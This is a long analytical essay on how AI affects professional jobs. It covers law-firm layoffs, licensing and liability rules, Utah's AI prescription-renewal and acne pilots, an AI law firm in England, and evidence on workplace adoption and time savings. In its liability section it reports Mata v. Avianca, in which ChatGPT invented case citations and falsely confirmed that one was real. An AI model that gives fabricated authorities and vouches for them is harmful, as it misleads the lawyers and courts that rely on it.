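The saving in Sweden came from dropping most second readings. American radiologists usually read mammograms alone, so the same software would save them much less. Mammograms are also a small part of the job, which includes reading other kinds of scan, performing procedures such as biopsies, and talking with other doctors. Older populations and cheaper scanning have also increased the number of images to read.

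Radiology is therefore a reason not to infer job losses from a tool's performance on one task. It is weaker evidence about the effects of generative AI, because software that reads mammograms does only that. A language model can draft the report, summarise the patient's history and answer the referring doctor's questions, so it could save time across much more of the working day.

### Law-firm layoffs

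Layoff announcements attract more attention than employment statistics but are much worse evidence of AI's effect on jobs. They leave out hiring, and firms choose which reason to give. A firm may blame AI to make cost-cutting look like modernisation, or describe replacing staff with software as restructuring.

K&L Gates, an international law firm, announced in July 2026 that it would cut about 10% of its support staff. Winter (2026), in *K&L Gates to axe 10% of support staff*, quotes the firm's managing partner as saying that the decision followed a months-long review of its structure, partly to "support future growth". This explanation is too general to show what specifically led to the cuts.

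Winter lists Clifford Chance and Baker McKenzie among the firms that had already made similar cuts. Both gave AI as one of several reasons. Clifford Chance also cited lower demand for some support services and a shift of work to cheaper offices abroad, while Baker McKenzie described a wider review of how its support staff work. It is unclear from either explanation how many of the jobs software had taken over, and moving a job abroad would reduce the London headcount as much as automating it.

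All three firms cut support staff, such as those in marketing, finance or document services, rather than lawyers. These cuts fit the decline in clerical work in the federal figures. They are also consistent with record employment in the legal sector, because firms can hire lawyers while cutting other jobs, and because the cuts are spread over many countries.

The largest recent case has a different cause. Weil, Gotshal & Manges, a leading New York firm, gave notice in November 2026 that it would lay off 888 people in New York. Another 107 people in California are affected. Li (2026) reports in *Weil Gotshal gives notice of intent to lay off nearly 1K employees* that the layoffs follow the leadership's decision to dissolve the firm after a string of partners left and merger talks with a rival failed. Hundreds of its lawyers have already found new jobs, some at competing firms. A count of law-firm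 layoffs in 2026 would include nearly a thousand people from Weil, although most of the work its lawyers did has probably moved with them.

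## Licensing rules, liability and pilots that relax them

Lawyers, doctors and auditors need a licence, unlike the clerks and law-firm support staff whose jobs have shrunk most clearly so far. It is hard to tell how much licensing has protected them, because their work is also harder to reduce to a procedure. For some tasks, though, the law is clearly the limit on automation. Software can work out that a patient's blood-pressure prescription is due for a 90-day renewal and send it to a pharmacy, but outside a few pilots a licensed person still has to approve it.

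### Reserved acts

In the United States, each state decides who may prescribe drugs, and a pharmacist generally needs an order from one of those people to dispense them. The exceptions are narrow. For example, a Utah pharmacist may refill a non-controlled drug in an emergency without the prescriber's approval, but only for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026).

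The states also ban the unauthorised practice of law. Definitions vary, but many distinguish general information, which anyone may publish, from advice that applies the law to a particular person's facts. A chatbot arguably gives such advice whenever it tells someone what to do about a dispute they have described. The bans apply to whoever supplies the advice, so they don't stop people from representing themselves with a chatbot's help.

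England restricts much less legal work. Anyone may give legal advice for a fee, but only authorised people may do six kinds of work, including conducting lawsuits for others and speaking for them in court.

Some states have passed bans that specifically target AI. Illinois prohibited its use in therapeutic decision-making in August 2025, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. A Nevada law from the same year forbids AI systems from providing mental healthcare, with fines of up to $15,000. Therapists there may use AI only for administrative tasks and must review its output, according to a summary by the Kansas Behavioral Sciences Regulatory Board.

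### Who answers for a mistake

A patient or client who sues for malpractice usually has to show that the professional took less care than a reasonable colleague would have, and that this caused the harm. Relying on software is not in itself a defence. Under Utah's 2024 AI law, providers who break its rules cannot defend themselves by blaming the AI or its manufacturer, according to the National Law Review.

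The standard of reasonable care also gives professionals a reason to reject good advice. Doctors who harm a patient by departing from usual practice on an AI's suggestion have a weak defence, while those who ignore correct advice and do what most colleagues would have done are usually safe from liability. This might partly explain why clinicians in working clinics reject sound recommendations, but it cannot explain why doctors did so in the written-case experiments, where nobody could sue them. The incentive would weaken if using AI became part of usual practice.

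In July 2024 the American Bar Association advised that lawyers must understand the AI tools they use, protect clients' confidential information and verify the output as closely as the task requires. Lawyers who bill by the hour may charge only for the time they spend. In federal court, lawyers who sign a filing also certify that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law and the facts.

*Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in 2023, is the best-known example of what happens when lawyers skip that inquiry. Lawyers for a passenger suing an airline over a knee injury filed a brief citing nonexistent decisions generated by ChatGPT. The airline's lawyers could not find them. When the judge ordered copies, the passenger's lawyers submitted texts that were also invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and the answer was yes. The judge fined the two lawyers and their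 firm $5,000 and made them write to each judge falsely named as an author of the decisions. The judge punished them for failing to check the cases and for standing by them after doubts arose, but saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool.

The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material. It had more than 500 entries worldwide by November 2025 and was growing by two or three a day. If that pace held, the total is now well over 1,000. Many of the people involved had no lawyer. The count cannot show how often AI-assisted filings contain inventions, because nobody knows how many such filings there are or how many inventions courts miss.

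### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has gone further than most states in relaxing these rules. Since 2024 its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has been able to suspend particular state rules for one company at a time, if the agency that regulates the industry agrees. Each suspension lasts up to 12 months, and the office may extend it twice.

The company Doctronic signed an agreement in October 2025 and began renewing prescriptions in January 2026. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out how a renewal works:

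1. The patient proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The system checks a national prescription database for a more recent prescription.
3. The AI asks about the condition, side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent tests.
4. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the AI approves another 30, 60 or 90 days. If not, it passes the request to a doctor.

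Patients pay $4 per renewal, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. The AI may not start a patient on a new drug or change a dose. The approved list had 192 drugs, mostly for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, and no controlled substances. The state has since removed two, flecainide (for irregular heartbeat) and butalbital (a sedative in some headache pills).

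The agreement sets out three phases, in which doctors review less as the pilot goes on.

| Phase | Patients | Doctors' review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone later | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Utah later tightened the first phase. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now leaves that phase separately, after 250 prescriptions in the group and with the office's approval. The signed agreement requires doctors to check every renewal in phase two, and the contract changes that the state lists do not alter this. Some accounts, including Dinsmore's, say instead that doctors check only about 10% of renewals as soon as the first phase ends.

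Every renewal goes out under a licensed doctor's name, and patients keep their right to sue. But the state has promised not to discipline that doctor merely for being the named prescriber and relying on the AI without contacting the patient. This weakens doctors' usual reason to read a renewal before signing it, and in phase three most renewals will go out under the name of a doctor who has not read them.

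Doctronic's terms of service initially left patients' right to sue in doubt. They stated the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May 2026 the office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. The state now bars companies in the programme from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm and requires them to insure against it or cover the cost themselves.

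### The first five months

In May 2026, while doctors were still approving every renewal, the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor.

Reports differ on how often doctors agreed with the renewals that Doctronic's AI recommended in Utah's pilot because some count only the first doctor's approval and others count approval by either of two doctors. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the first figure, 91%. In the other 9% of cases, the first doctor wanted more information, such as a lab result, and a second doctor reviewed the case. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two approved in 97% of cases.

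The 91% is a better measure than the 97% of how often doctors agree with the AI. A second doctor reviewed only the cases where the first had doubts, so the second review could only raise the approval rate. If two doctors each approved 91% of renewals independently, at least one would approve 99% of them, while both would approve only 83%. The 97% shows that doctors disagree with one another, since the second doctor overruled the first in about two-thirds of the disputed cases.

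Doctors thought 31% of the requests the AI passed to them did not need a doctor.

| | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal (72) | 66 | 6 |
| AI passed the request to a doctor (28) | 19 | 9 |

Doctors therefore agreed with the AI's choice about 85% of the time. The AI recommended six renewals that a doctor would have held back. These matter most for safety, because in later phases the AI would send such renewals straight to the pharmacy. Most may have been harmless. Doctronic rated its early disagreements from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot.

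Neither TechTarget nor Fierce Healthcare gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare notes that the sample was small. If there were 250 requests, the 91% would be based on 180 recommended renewals and have a margin of error of about four percentage points.

The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, and they judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a symptom, or the patient left it out, the reviewing doctor would probably miss it too. The state has since begun an independent review.

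Doctronic's earlier figures were higher. The state had cited company data in which the AI matched doctors more than 99% of the time, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026). In its application, Doctronic reported a similar figure from its own study of 500 urgent-care video visits. The AI's treatment plan aligned with the doctor's in 99.2% of those visits and its leading diagnosis in 81%. None of this tested renewals. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Utah should have asked for renewal data before the launch.

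### The medical board's objection

On 20 April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) strongly recommended that the state suspend the pilot immediately. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They argued that a clinician must reassess the patient at every refill, because the dose may need changing or a new drug may interact with the old one. Without that reassessment, patients can stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

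The state refused the next day. Officials wrote in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care, and that the board's role is advisory. The board ratified its letter unanimously in May, according to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026), and a joint working group now discusses new proposals with the office.

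The state's reply covers only the first phase, but the pilot is meant to test whether doctors can stop reviewing every renewal. The state argues more convincingly in its May memorandum that ordinary renewals often fall short of the board's standard too. In many clinics, a covering clinician works through a queue of requests with little individual review. A fair comparison would therefore be with that practice, but the pilot does not measure how often it leads to mistakes.

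The memorandum also gives the board's doctors some support. It argues that the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring, which would limit the harm from missing information. But it then proposes a blood test within 30 days of the first refill of chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug on the list, and screening questions about bleeding before each refill of three drugs that prevent clots. There is a separate dispute over whether the system should have to see the patient's full medical record.

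### First prescriptions for acne

In October 2026 Utah extended the approach from renewals to first prescriptions. Nolla Health's app can diagnose mild acne in adults from photographs of the face and answers to set questions. It can prescribe creams and other topical treatments, but only those approved in advance. The service starts at $4.99 a month.

Utah's pilot of AI-issued initial prescriptions, which runs until October 2027, reduces the doctor's role in stages (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves each prescription before the patient gets it. For the next 500, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews them daily afterwards. After that, a doctor reviews a weekly sample. Two press accounts that disagree about the doctor's role are therefore both partly right. *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions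 Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (Vohnoutka, 2026) describes a program that prescribes without a doctor, while *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes one under physician oversight.

Nolla's pilot may carry less risk of serious harm than Doctronic's, although it gives the AI more of the doctor's job. Diagnosing a new condition is riskier than continuing a treatment that a doctor chose, but a mistake with an acne cream is usually easy to reverse, whereas a mistaken renewal of a blood thinner may not be.

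A state can suspend only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the app might count as a medical device needing review by the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It is also unclear whether federal law lets software write a prescription at all. Utah says its pilots do not affect the FDA's authority, but that does not answer either question.

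### An AI law firm in England

Garfield AI is the closest legal counterpart. The Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates most English law firms, announced in May 2025 that it had authorised Garfield, the first firm to provide its legal services through AI. Garfield helps small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small-claims court. At launch, a polite reminder cost £2 and a formal letter before legal action cost £7.50.

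Garfield needed permission because it conducts litigation, one of England's six reserved kinds of legal work. The regulator did not have to suspend any rule, since it already licenses firms as well as individuals. Named solicitors are accountable for everything the system does, and the firm must carry insurance. The client approves each step, and the system may not propose case law, which avoids the error the lawyers made in *Mata*. Philip Young, the solicitor who co-founded Garfield, began by checking every document and planned to check only a sample later, much as in Utah.

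Authorisation means that the regulator found these safeguards adequate as described. Showing that the service works would require comparing its clients with small businesses that file on their own, both on the share of debts they recover and on the share of their claims that fail because of a technical error.

### What a small pilot can measure

Pilots like Utah's are good for checking practical details, such as whether identity checks work, which drugs cause disagreements and how often the AI hands over a case it could have handled. They are much less useful for detecting rare harm, because even if none of a service's *n* patients suffers serious harm, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3 ÷ *n* (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval).

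| Patients with no serious harm | Highest plausible rate of harm |
|---|---|
| 250 | 1 in 83 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,333 |

In the first phase, a doctor approves every renewal, so a good safety record in that phase reflects the AI and the doctor together. Evidence about the AI working alone starts with the next 1,000 patients. Even if none of them came to harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be one patient in 400, which would be unacceptable for a service that renewed millions of prescriptions.

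Utah had received no reports of serious incidents after about three months. But Doctronic only has to report complaints it receives and harm it learns of, and a patient who ends up in hospital may never tell the company. Researchers in the Kenyan trial of AI Consult phoned patients in both groups to ask what had happened. Utah has no comparison group, and the people who choose an online renewal service may be healthier or more organised than other patients.

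The system can also change during the pilot. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune it to approve more renewals, because doctors had found it too cautious. That would save doctors time, but it could also let through more renewals that need a closer look, and the first five months' results would no longer describe the system in use. Mello (2026) warns in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* that once an AI system is accepted, its vendor may be able to make significant changes with less scrutiny than the original received.

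The pilot cannot yet show whether doctors save time, because in the first phase they review every request. Based on the published percentages, roughly 28 of every 100 requests would still go to a doctor in phase three, and doctors would also review a 5–10% sample of the other 72, which adds between four and seven. They would handle about 32 to 35 requests instead of 100. Their hours would fall by less than that, because the requests that reach a doctor are the complicated ones.

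The saving may not go to the patient's usual doctor either. By one estimate in the state's memorandum, 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. Helping these adults keep taking their medicines may be the pilot's largest benefit, but it would not reduce any doctor's workload if nobody was handling their renewals before.

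## Software and workflow changes that automation depends on

AI can help with most professional tasks without a regulator's approval, yet firms still give it far less work than tests of the models suggest it could do. Even a model that drafts deal memos well is no use until someone gives it the documents, decides who will check the draft, and clears its use with the client. These arrangements take time and money, and earlier technologies needed similar ones before they brought benefits.

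### Why earlier technologies paid off late

Economists call a technology general-purpose if it spreads through most industries, keeps improving, and leads its users to invent new ways of working. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) takes this definition from Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg and classes AI as general-purpose. The new ways of working, and the training and software they require, are called complementary investment.

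Electricity is the standard example of a technology whose large gains depended on reorganizing work. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, retell the history from a 1990 article by the economic historian Paul David. Many factories first replaced their central steam engine with a central electric motor and changed nothing else, which gained them little. The large gains came when they gave machines their own small motors and rearranged the factory floor to follow the order of the work, which took decades. A law firm that lets a junior lawyer draft with AI but keeps the same chain of reviews is in roughly the same position as the factories that had replaced only the engine.

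Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain why productivity statistics can look poor while firms make such changes. Suppose a firm of 100 people produces 100 units of work a year. For one year, ten of them stop serving clients to reorganise files and write new procedures. Output falls to 90, so measured productivity drops by 10%, although the firm has built something valuable that its accounts don't count as output. The next year everyone returns to client work and the new procedures raise output to 120. Measured productivity rises by a third, which exaggerates the improvement because the year of preparation isn't counted as an input. They call this dip and later rise the productivity J-curve.

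The J-curve theory is hard to test early on, because a firm investing for later gains and a firm whose AI tools don't work very well can both show flat productivity. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the small labour-market effects in Denmark as consistent with the J-curve, but they are equally consistent with AI saving little time.

Better evidence comes from comparing firms that had already made some of the investment with firms that had not. Schubert (2026), in *Organizational Technology Ladders*, studied American firms that moved to remote work during the pandemic. The move forced many of them to buy cloud systems, put their data online and hire people who could run both. Firms that were already good with technology may have been more likely to go remote, so Schubert relied on pressure from outside the firm, measured by how likely other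 employers competing for the same workers were to offer remote jobs. A 10-percentage-point rise in a firm's share of remote job adverts in 2021–22 raised the share of its adverts mentioning generative AI in 2023–24 by 0.4 percentage points.

The effect is modest, and job adverts show what a firm officially hires for rather than what its staff do. But the finding supports the idea that old investments make new ones cheaper. Bresnahan (2024), in *What innovation paths for AI to become a GPT?*, notes that AI's early commercial successes came where firms did not have to overhaul their digital systems first, and that wider use will require that overhaul.

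### How fast AI is spreading

AI may spread faster than earlier technologies did. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) notes that electricity took more than 30 years to reach farm households after cities had it, and that the internet took about five years to reach the level of use AI reached in two. The Harvard Gazette (2024) reports that nearly 40% of American adults under 65 had used generative AI by August 2024, while the internet had reached 20% after two years and the personal computer 20% after three.

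AI has spread less remarkably at work. Bick, Blandin and Deming found that workers took up generative AI about as fast as they had taken up the personal computer, counting from each technology's first mass-market product. The comparison depends heavily on the starting point. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* starts earlier, with the 2012 image-recognition program AlexNet, and counts about six years from there to a first usable product, the same as for computing and compared with fourteen years for electricity. Measured this way, AI has spread quickly at work, but there are precedents both for its speed and for firms lagging behind their own workers.

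Estimates of AI use among firms vary greatly with the method of counting. TechInformed reports on a Federal Reserve note in which 18% of American firms use AI, but 78% of employment is at firms that do. Large employers explain much of the gap, since firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of all firms and only 26.6% of employment, but they can't easily explain all of it. If every firm with 50 or more employees used AI, those firms would account for about 73% of employment, and the small firms needed to reach 18% of all firms would add about 4%. The 18% and 78% figures can therefore both be true only if practically every larger firm uses AI somewhere, so they probably rest on different definitions of use.

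Neither figure measures how deeply firms use AI. A hospital with 5,000 staff counts in full even if only its marketing department has a chatbot. Nearly 90% of individual users open an AI tool every week, but only a quarter do so every day, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*. The figures also don't show why the remaining firms haven't adopted AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says organisational friction, the work of connecting systems, and cost may slow adoption, but it doesn't estimate how much each one matters.

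### What Copilot changed at 66 firms

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on AI in ordinary office work. Three of its four authors work for Microsoft, which sells the tool they tested. Between September 2023 and October 2024, 66 large firms recruited 7,137 workers and randomly gave about half of them Microsoft 365 Copilot, which puts a language model inside the email, document and meeting software they already used. The software's logs recorded how long people spent on each activity over six months, but not what they wrote.

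The average worker with Copilot spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email, about 3% of a 40-hour week. The table gives the estimates for regular users, those who used Copilot in at least half the weeks.

| Measure | Before the experiment | Change for regular users |
|---|---|---|
| Email | 11.7 hours a week | −3.6 hours |
| Blocks of at least 30 minutes without email | 26.2 hours a week | +4.0 hours |
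| Video meetings | 5.2 hours a week | +0.2 hours (not significant) |
| Time from start to finish of a document with several authors | 288 hours | −73 hours |
| Documents completed as main editor | 0.76 a week | +0.07 (not significant) |

The figure of 3.6 hours is probably somewhat too high, because the method attributes the whole saving to regular users, including any time that occasional users saved.

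Workers used Copilot most often in meetings, where it can summarise the discussion and list follow-up tasks, but the time they spent there did not fall. Dillon and colleagues offer two explanations. Meetings may have become more useful, so people chose to do more in them. Or time in meetings may have stayed the same because changing a meeting requires the agreement of everyone who attends, and few of the others had Copilot. People can change how they handle their own inbox without that agreement. Dillon and colleagues prefer the second explanation because the mix of meetings hardly changed either.

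Documents with several authors are an exception. People finished them about a quarter faster, but did not speed up on documents with one author. Dillon and colleagues suggest that Copilot helps people keep track of colleagues' edits. Tracking edits this way doesn't require anyone else to change their habits.

The experiment could not test what happens when a whole team changes at once, because the median worker had only one close colleague with Copilot. Results were similar in the half of the sample with more such colleagues, but even there only 37% of close colleagues had access on average.

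The firm a person worked for explained about 26% of the variation in Copilot use, while their earlier habits with email, meetings and documents explained about 12%. Workers opened Copilot in 6.3% of weeks at the firm that used it least and in 75% at the firm that used it most. Everyone had the same product, so the differences probably come from training, management and the kind of work each firm does.

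### When AI saves time

An individual task has its own version of the problem. AI saves labour if

*p* + *c* + *e* × *r* < *h*

where *p* is the time spent prompting, *c* the time spent checking, *e* the share of outputs that turn out to be unusable, *r* the time it takes to redo one, and *h* the time the task takes by hand.

Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand. With AI, it takes 5 minutes of prompting, but 20% of the time the output is wrong and the whole task has to be redone by hand. Redoing the work adds an average of 12 minutes. With 20 minutes of checking, the total is 37 minutes and AI saves 23. With 45 minutes of checking, the total is 62 minutes, so doing the task by hand is quicker. The break-even point is 43 minutes of checking.

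| Checking time | 5% error rate | 20% error rate | 40% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 18 minutes | 27 minutes | 39 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 28 minutes | 37 minutes | 49 minutes |
| 45 minutes | 53 minutes | 62 minutes | 74 minutes |

In this example, a better way of checking that cuts the checking time from 45 minutes to 20 saves 25 minutes, while a better model that cuts the error rate from 20% to 5% saves 9. A better model's work should eventually need less checking too, but the people who must sign it may keep reading all of it until they have good evidence of how often the model is wrong.

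The time it takes to check work with software's help varies widely by task. A program can confirm in a second whether the two totals in a reconciliation agree. Checking a legal citation takes a few minutes if the tool opens the decision at the right passage, though the reader still has to judge whether the passage supports the point. Omissions are the slowest to catch, and looking for them in a memo can take nearly as long as writing it.

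The rule assumes that checking catches every error. Suppose instead that 20 minutes of checking catches only four errors in five, and that an error which reaches the client costs ten hours to put right. The average cost rises to about 59 minutes, and nearly all of the saving disappears:

- 5 minutes of prompting and 20 of checking
- 10 minutes of redoing the errors that the check caught (16% of tasks)
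- 24 minutes of repairing the errors it missed (4% of tasks)

Professionals also make mistakes without AI, so only the extra errors count against it. If a professional working alone would miss as many errors, the 24 minutes apply to both methods and AI is again well ahead.

Setting up the system also takes staff time. If connecting a model to a firm's files takes 200 hours and then saves 23 minutes per task, the firm has to do about 520 such tasks to recover the time. A firm that does 5,000 a year recovers it in under six weeks, while a sole practitioner who does 100 a year needs more than five years, and the software will have changed by then. This is one reason large employers adopt earlier.

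### Access to records

A model can only use the information it can reach. Utah had to decide how much of it an AI needs before renewing a prescription. Doctronic's system sees a national record of which drugs pharmacies have dispensed, but not necessarily the patient's medical record. In its memorandum of 6 May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy set out what the system could therefore miss:

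- A blood test may show that the patient's kidneys have weakened, which affects the safe dose of some diabetes and blood-pressure drugs.
- A new diagnosis of bipolar disorder can make a common type of antidepressant risky.
- A hospital may have stopped the drug last week, while the old prescription still looks active in the pharmacy data.

Patients may mention any of these if the AI asks, but some don't know their test results or don't see why a diagnosis matters.

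By 2021 about 96% of American acute-care hospitals and 78% of office-based doctors used certified electronic records, according to the memorandum. The obstacle now is that these systems often fail to exchange information. Pharmacists regularly find that a patient's medication lists do not match after the patient moves from one provider to another.

The office considered three options. The first was to let the AI renew a prescription only after it had retrieved the patient's record, or after the patient had a free remote appointment with a clinician, from which Doctronic would start its own record. The second was to require Doctronic to recommend these steps and ask patients who refused why. The third was to change nothing. The office recommended the second. It judged that a strict rule would add little safety, since the drug list already leaves out the medicines that depend most on recent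 tests, and that other prescribers and pharmacists often work with comparable information. It also wanted evidence from the pilot and from patients' reasons for refusing.

The memorandum weakens the comparison with other prescribers. Emergency doctors who lack the full record can examine the patient, and the illnesses they treat are usually short. Missing history matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot covers. The office also proposed requiring current laboratory values on file before three drugs that prevent clots are released, which would make access to at least part of the record compulsory for those patients.

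Sensitive records seem to limit AI use in office work as well. Bick and colleagues found that 16.8% of medical secretaries and administrative assistants use AI at work, compared with the 61% predicted from exposure scores. Among laundry and dry-cleaning workers, 49% use it, about twice the predicted share. The comparison does not separate the effect of privacy rules from other causes, such as hospitals' caution about new software. Bick and colleagues think workers find more uses for AI when they have freedom in how they do their jobs.

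Once a model has access, how it reaches the user still matters. In the Kenyan clinics and the emergency department, clinicians had to open the tool themselves and often didn't.

### The same model with and without support

The cleanest way to measure the value of complementary software is to keep the model the same and change the software around it. In Vals AI's legal research benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 answered about five times as many questions fully correctly with search tools as without them. That comparison did not involve users, but two randomised studies have tried something similar with them.

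In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026), 297 workers wrote two short professional briefs with AI. For the first, about half had an ordinary chat window beside their document. The others had the same window plus controls, generated by the AI for the task, that made them state their goals and break the work into steps before the AI wrote a draft. The controls led to better briefs. On the second brief, which everyone wrote without the controls, the workers who had used them still did better and wrote clearer instructions to the AI.

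The same people found the AI less helpful and more tiring. Law students also misjudged which tool had helped them more, so a firm that lets staff choose the software they find more pleasant may end up with the less useful one. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, did not preregister the study. It lasted one session plus a memory test three days later, so it provides little evidence about habits over months.

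*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), conducted on the Google Health app, compared a chatbot with minimal instructions to two versions of an agent that led people through fixed steps to prepare for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians who read the conversations rated the structured versions as more comprehensive, better suited to the patient's health, and about as safe as the chatbot. Users of the structured versions more often felt prepared and sure of what to ask. The survey came right after the conversation, so it cannot show whether the appointments went better or took less time.

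Both studies changed the interface but not the organisation. A more direct test would give two groups of a firm's lawyers the same model, connect it to the document system and precedents for only one group, and measure how long whole matters take.

### Clients, bills and payment rules

Lawyers may also need a client's agreement before they use AI on a matter. The American Bar Association's 2024 advice requires the client's informed consent before a lawyer enters confidential information into a tool that learns from what its users type, and a general clause in the engagement letter isn't enough. Many vendors promise law firms that their tools won't learn from clients' data, which avoids that requirement. But some corporate clients set their own limits, so a lawyer may have to follow a different policy for each client. Unless the firm has software that blocks the tool on matters where a client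 has refused, the safest course for the lawyer is not to use it at all.

Clients are now at least as likely to complain that their lawyers use AI too little as that they use it too much. LawFuel's *Ropes & Gray Gives Juniors 400 Hours to Learn AI* (2026) reports that 70% of in-house lawyers expect AI to make their outside firms more productive, while 6% think most of their firms have achieved this. The telecommunications company AT&T has moved thousands of hours of outside work to an in-house AI unit of about 38 people, and plans to cut its national list of law firms from about 30 to between 18 and 20.

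Hourly billing weakens a firm's reason to respond. If a lawyer charges $400 an hour and AI cuts a 60-minute task to 37 minutes, the bill falls by about $153. The firm has paid for the software, the connections and the training, but the client receives the saving. A firm can still come out ahead by filling the spare 23 minutes with other paid work, by moving to fixed fees, or by keeping a client who would otherwise have done what AT&T did. A company's own legal department doesn't have this conflict because it pays for the hours and keeps whatever it saves.

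Payment rules have a similar effect in medicine. American insurers generally pay a clinic for each visit or procedure. Renewing a prescription between visits usually earns nothing, so a clinic that automates renewals saves unpaid work without losing income. If an AI interview replaced a visit, the clinic would lose the payment for it, even if the patient did just as well. Exceptions include the American billing code introduced in 2021 for software that checks retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease without a specialist. Doctronic avoids the issue in Utah by charging patients directly. Ambient scribes fit the existing rules because the doctor still sees the patient and bills for the visit, which may help explain why clinics have adopted them so readily.

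### Training time and legal engineers

Ten minutes of training made law students more likely to use AI in an examination, but learning to reorganise work takes much longer. Ropes & Gray, a large American law firm, lets first-year associates count about 380 hours of AI training and experiments towards their annual target of 1,900 hours, and does not bill clients for that time. It also entered 25 teams of junior lawyers in a competition to build AI tools for real workflows.

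At 23 minutes saved per task, an associate would have to do about 1,000 one-hour tasks with AI to recover the 380 hours. That is more than half a year's work, so the programme makes sense only if the associates stay or the rest of the firm uses what they build. The firm plans to use the competition's results firmwide. LawFuel reports no comparison with associates who were not given the hours, so neither the hours nor the competition is evidence yet that trained associates work faster.

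People who have used AI for longer apply it to more of their tasks, so experience may teach them much of what they need without formal courses. Bick and colleagues also found that people whose jobs make them likely to use AI at work are more likely to use it at home. They interpret both patterns as a sign that learning the tool takes effort once and then helps with many tasks.

Some firms are instead hiring legal engineers, who turn a lawyer's working method into a system that a model can follow, for example by specifying which clauses to look for, where the documents are and when to pass a question to a person. Krajelis (2026) reports in *The rise of the legal engineer* that 46 lawyers left the 200 highest-earning American firms for AI companies in the first half of 2026, and 15 of them became legal engineers. Jana Elmore, a litigation associate with a decade of experience and no technical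 background, became a legal engineer at the AI company Legora after an offer in 2025.

Mary O'Carroll, who runs a legal engineering consultancy, told Krajelis that firms are now held back by a lack of people who can turn legal work into working systems, rather than by technology. O'Carroll sells that service. The 46 departures are also a tiny number among firms that employ well over 100,000 lawyers. However, the count leaves out people law firms hire or retrain for the same work, often under titles that mention innovation. David Wang, chief innovation officer at the law firm Cooley, says the role has no fixed definition, which makes demand for it hard to measure.

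### Whether agents will remove the need

Much complementary software exists because a chatbot cannot open a file or fill in a form. An agent can, so it might use a firm's existing programs much as a new employee does, without the firm having to build special connections. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* sets out the stronger view that the slow spread of past technologies is a poor guide to how fast AI will spread, because AI can speed up its own integration. Unlike an electric motor, which could not redesign the factory, an agent can write the connecting software, draft the new procedure and test it overnight.

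The best evidence comes from Johnston and colleagues, most of whom work for OpenAI. They studied the company's agent Codex, which people first used mainly for programming. OpenAI's legal and recruiting staff hardly used it in January 2026. By early April it produced about 20% of their AI output, measured in tokens (the small units of text that models read and write), and within another month about 75%. The change took about four months, compared with decades in factories.

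Codex has spread much less outside OpenAI. In June it produced only 1.9% of the AI output of the average legal user at other organisations. Johnston and colleagues argue that use would be similar everywhere if capability were all that mattered, so the gap must come from access to files, management, skills and ways of reviewing the work. OpenAI's staff also had unlimited use, training sessions and colleagues who knew the models well, so the company had quickly made the complementary investment.

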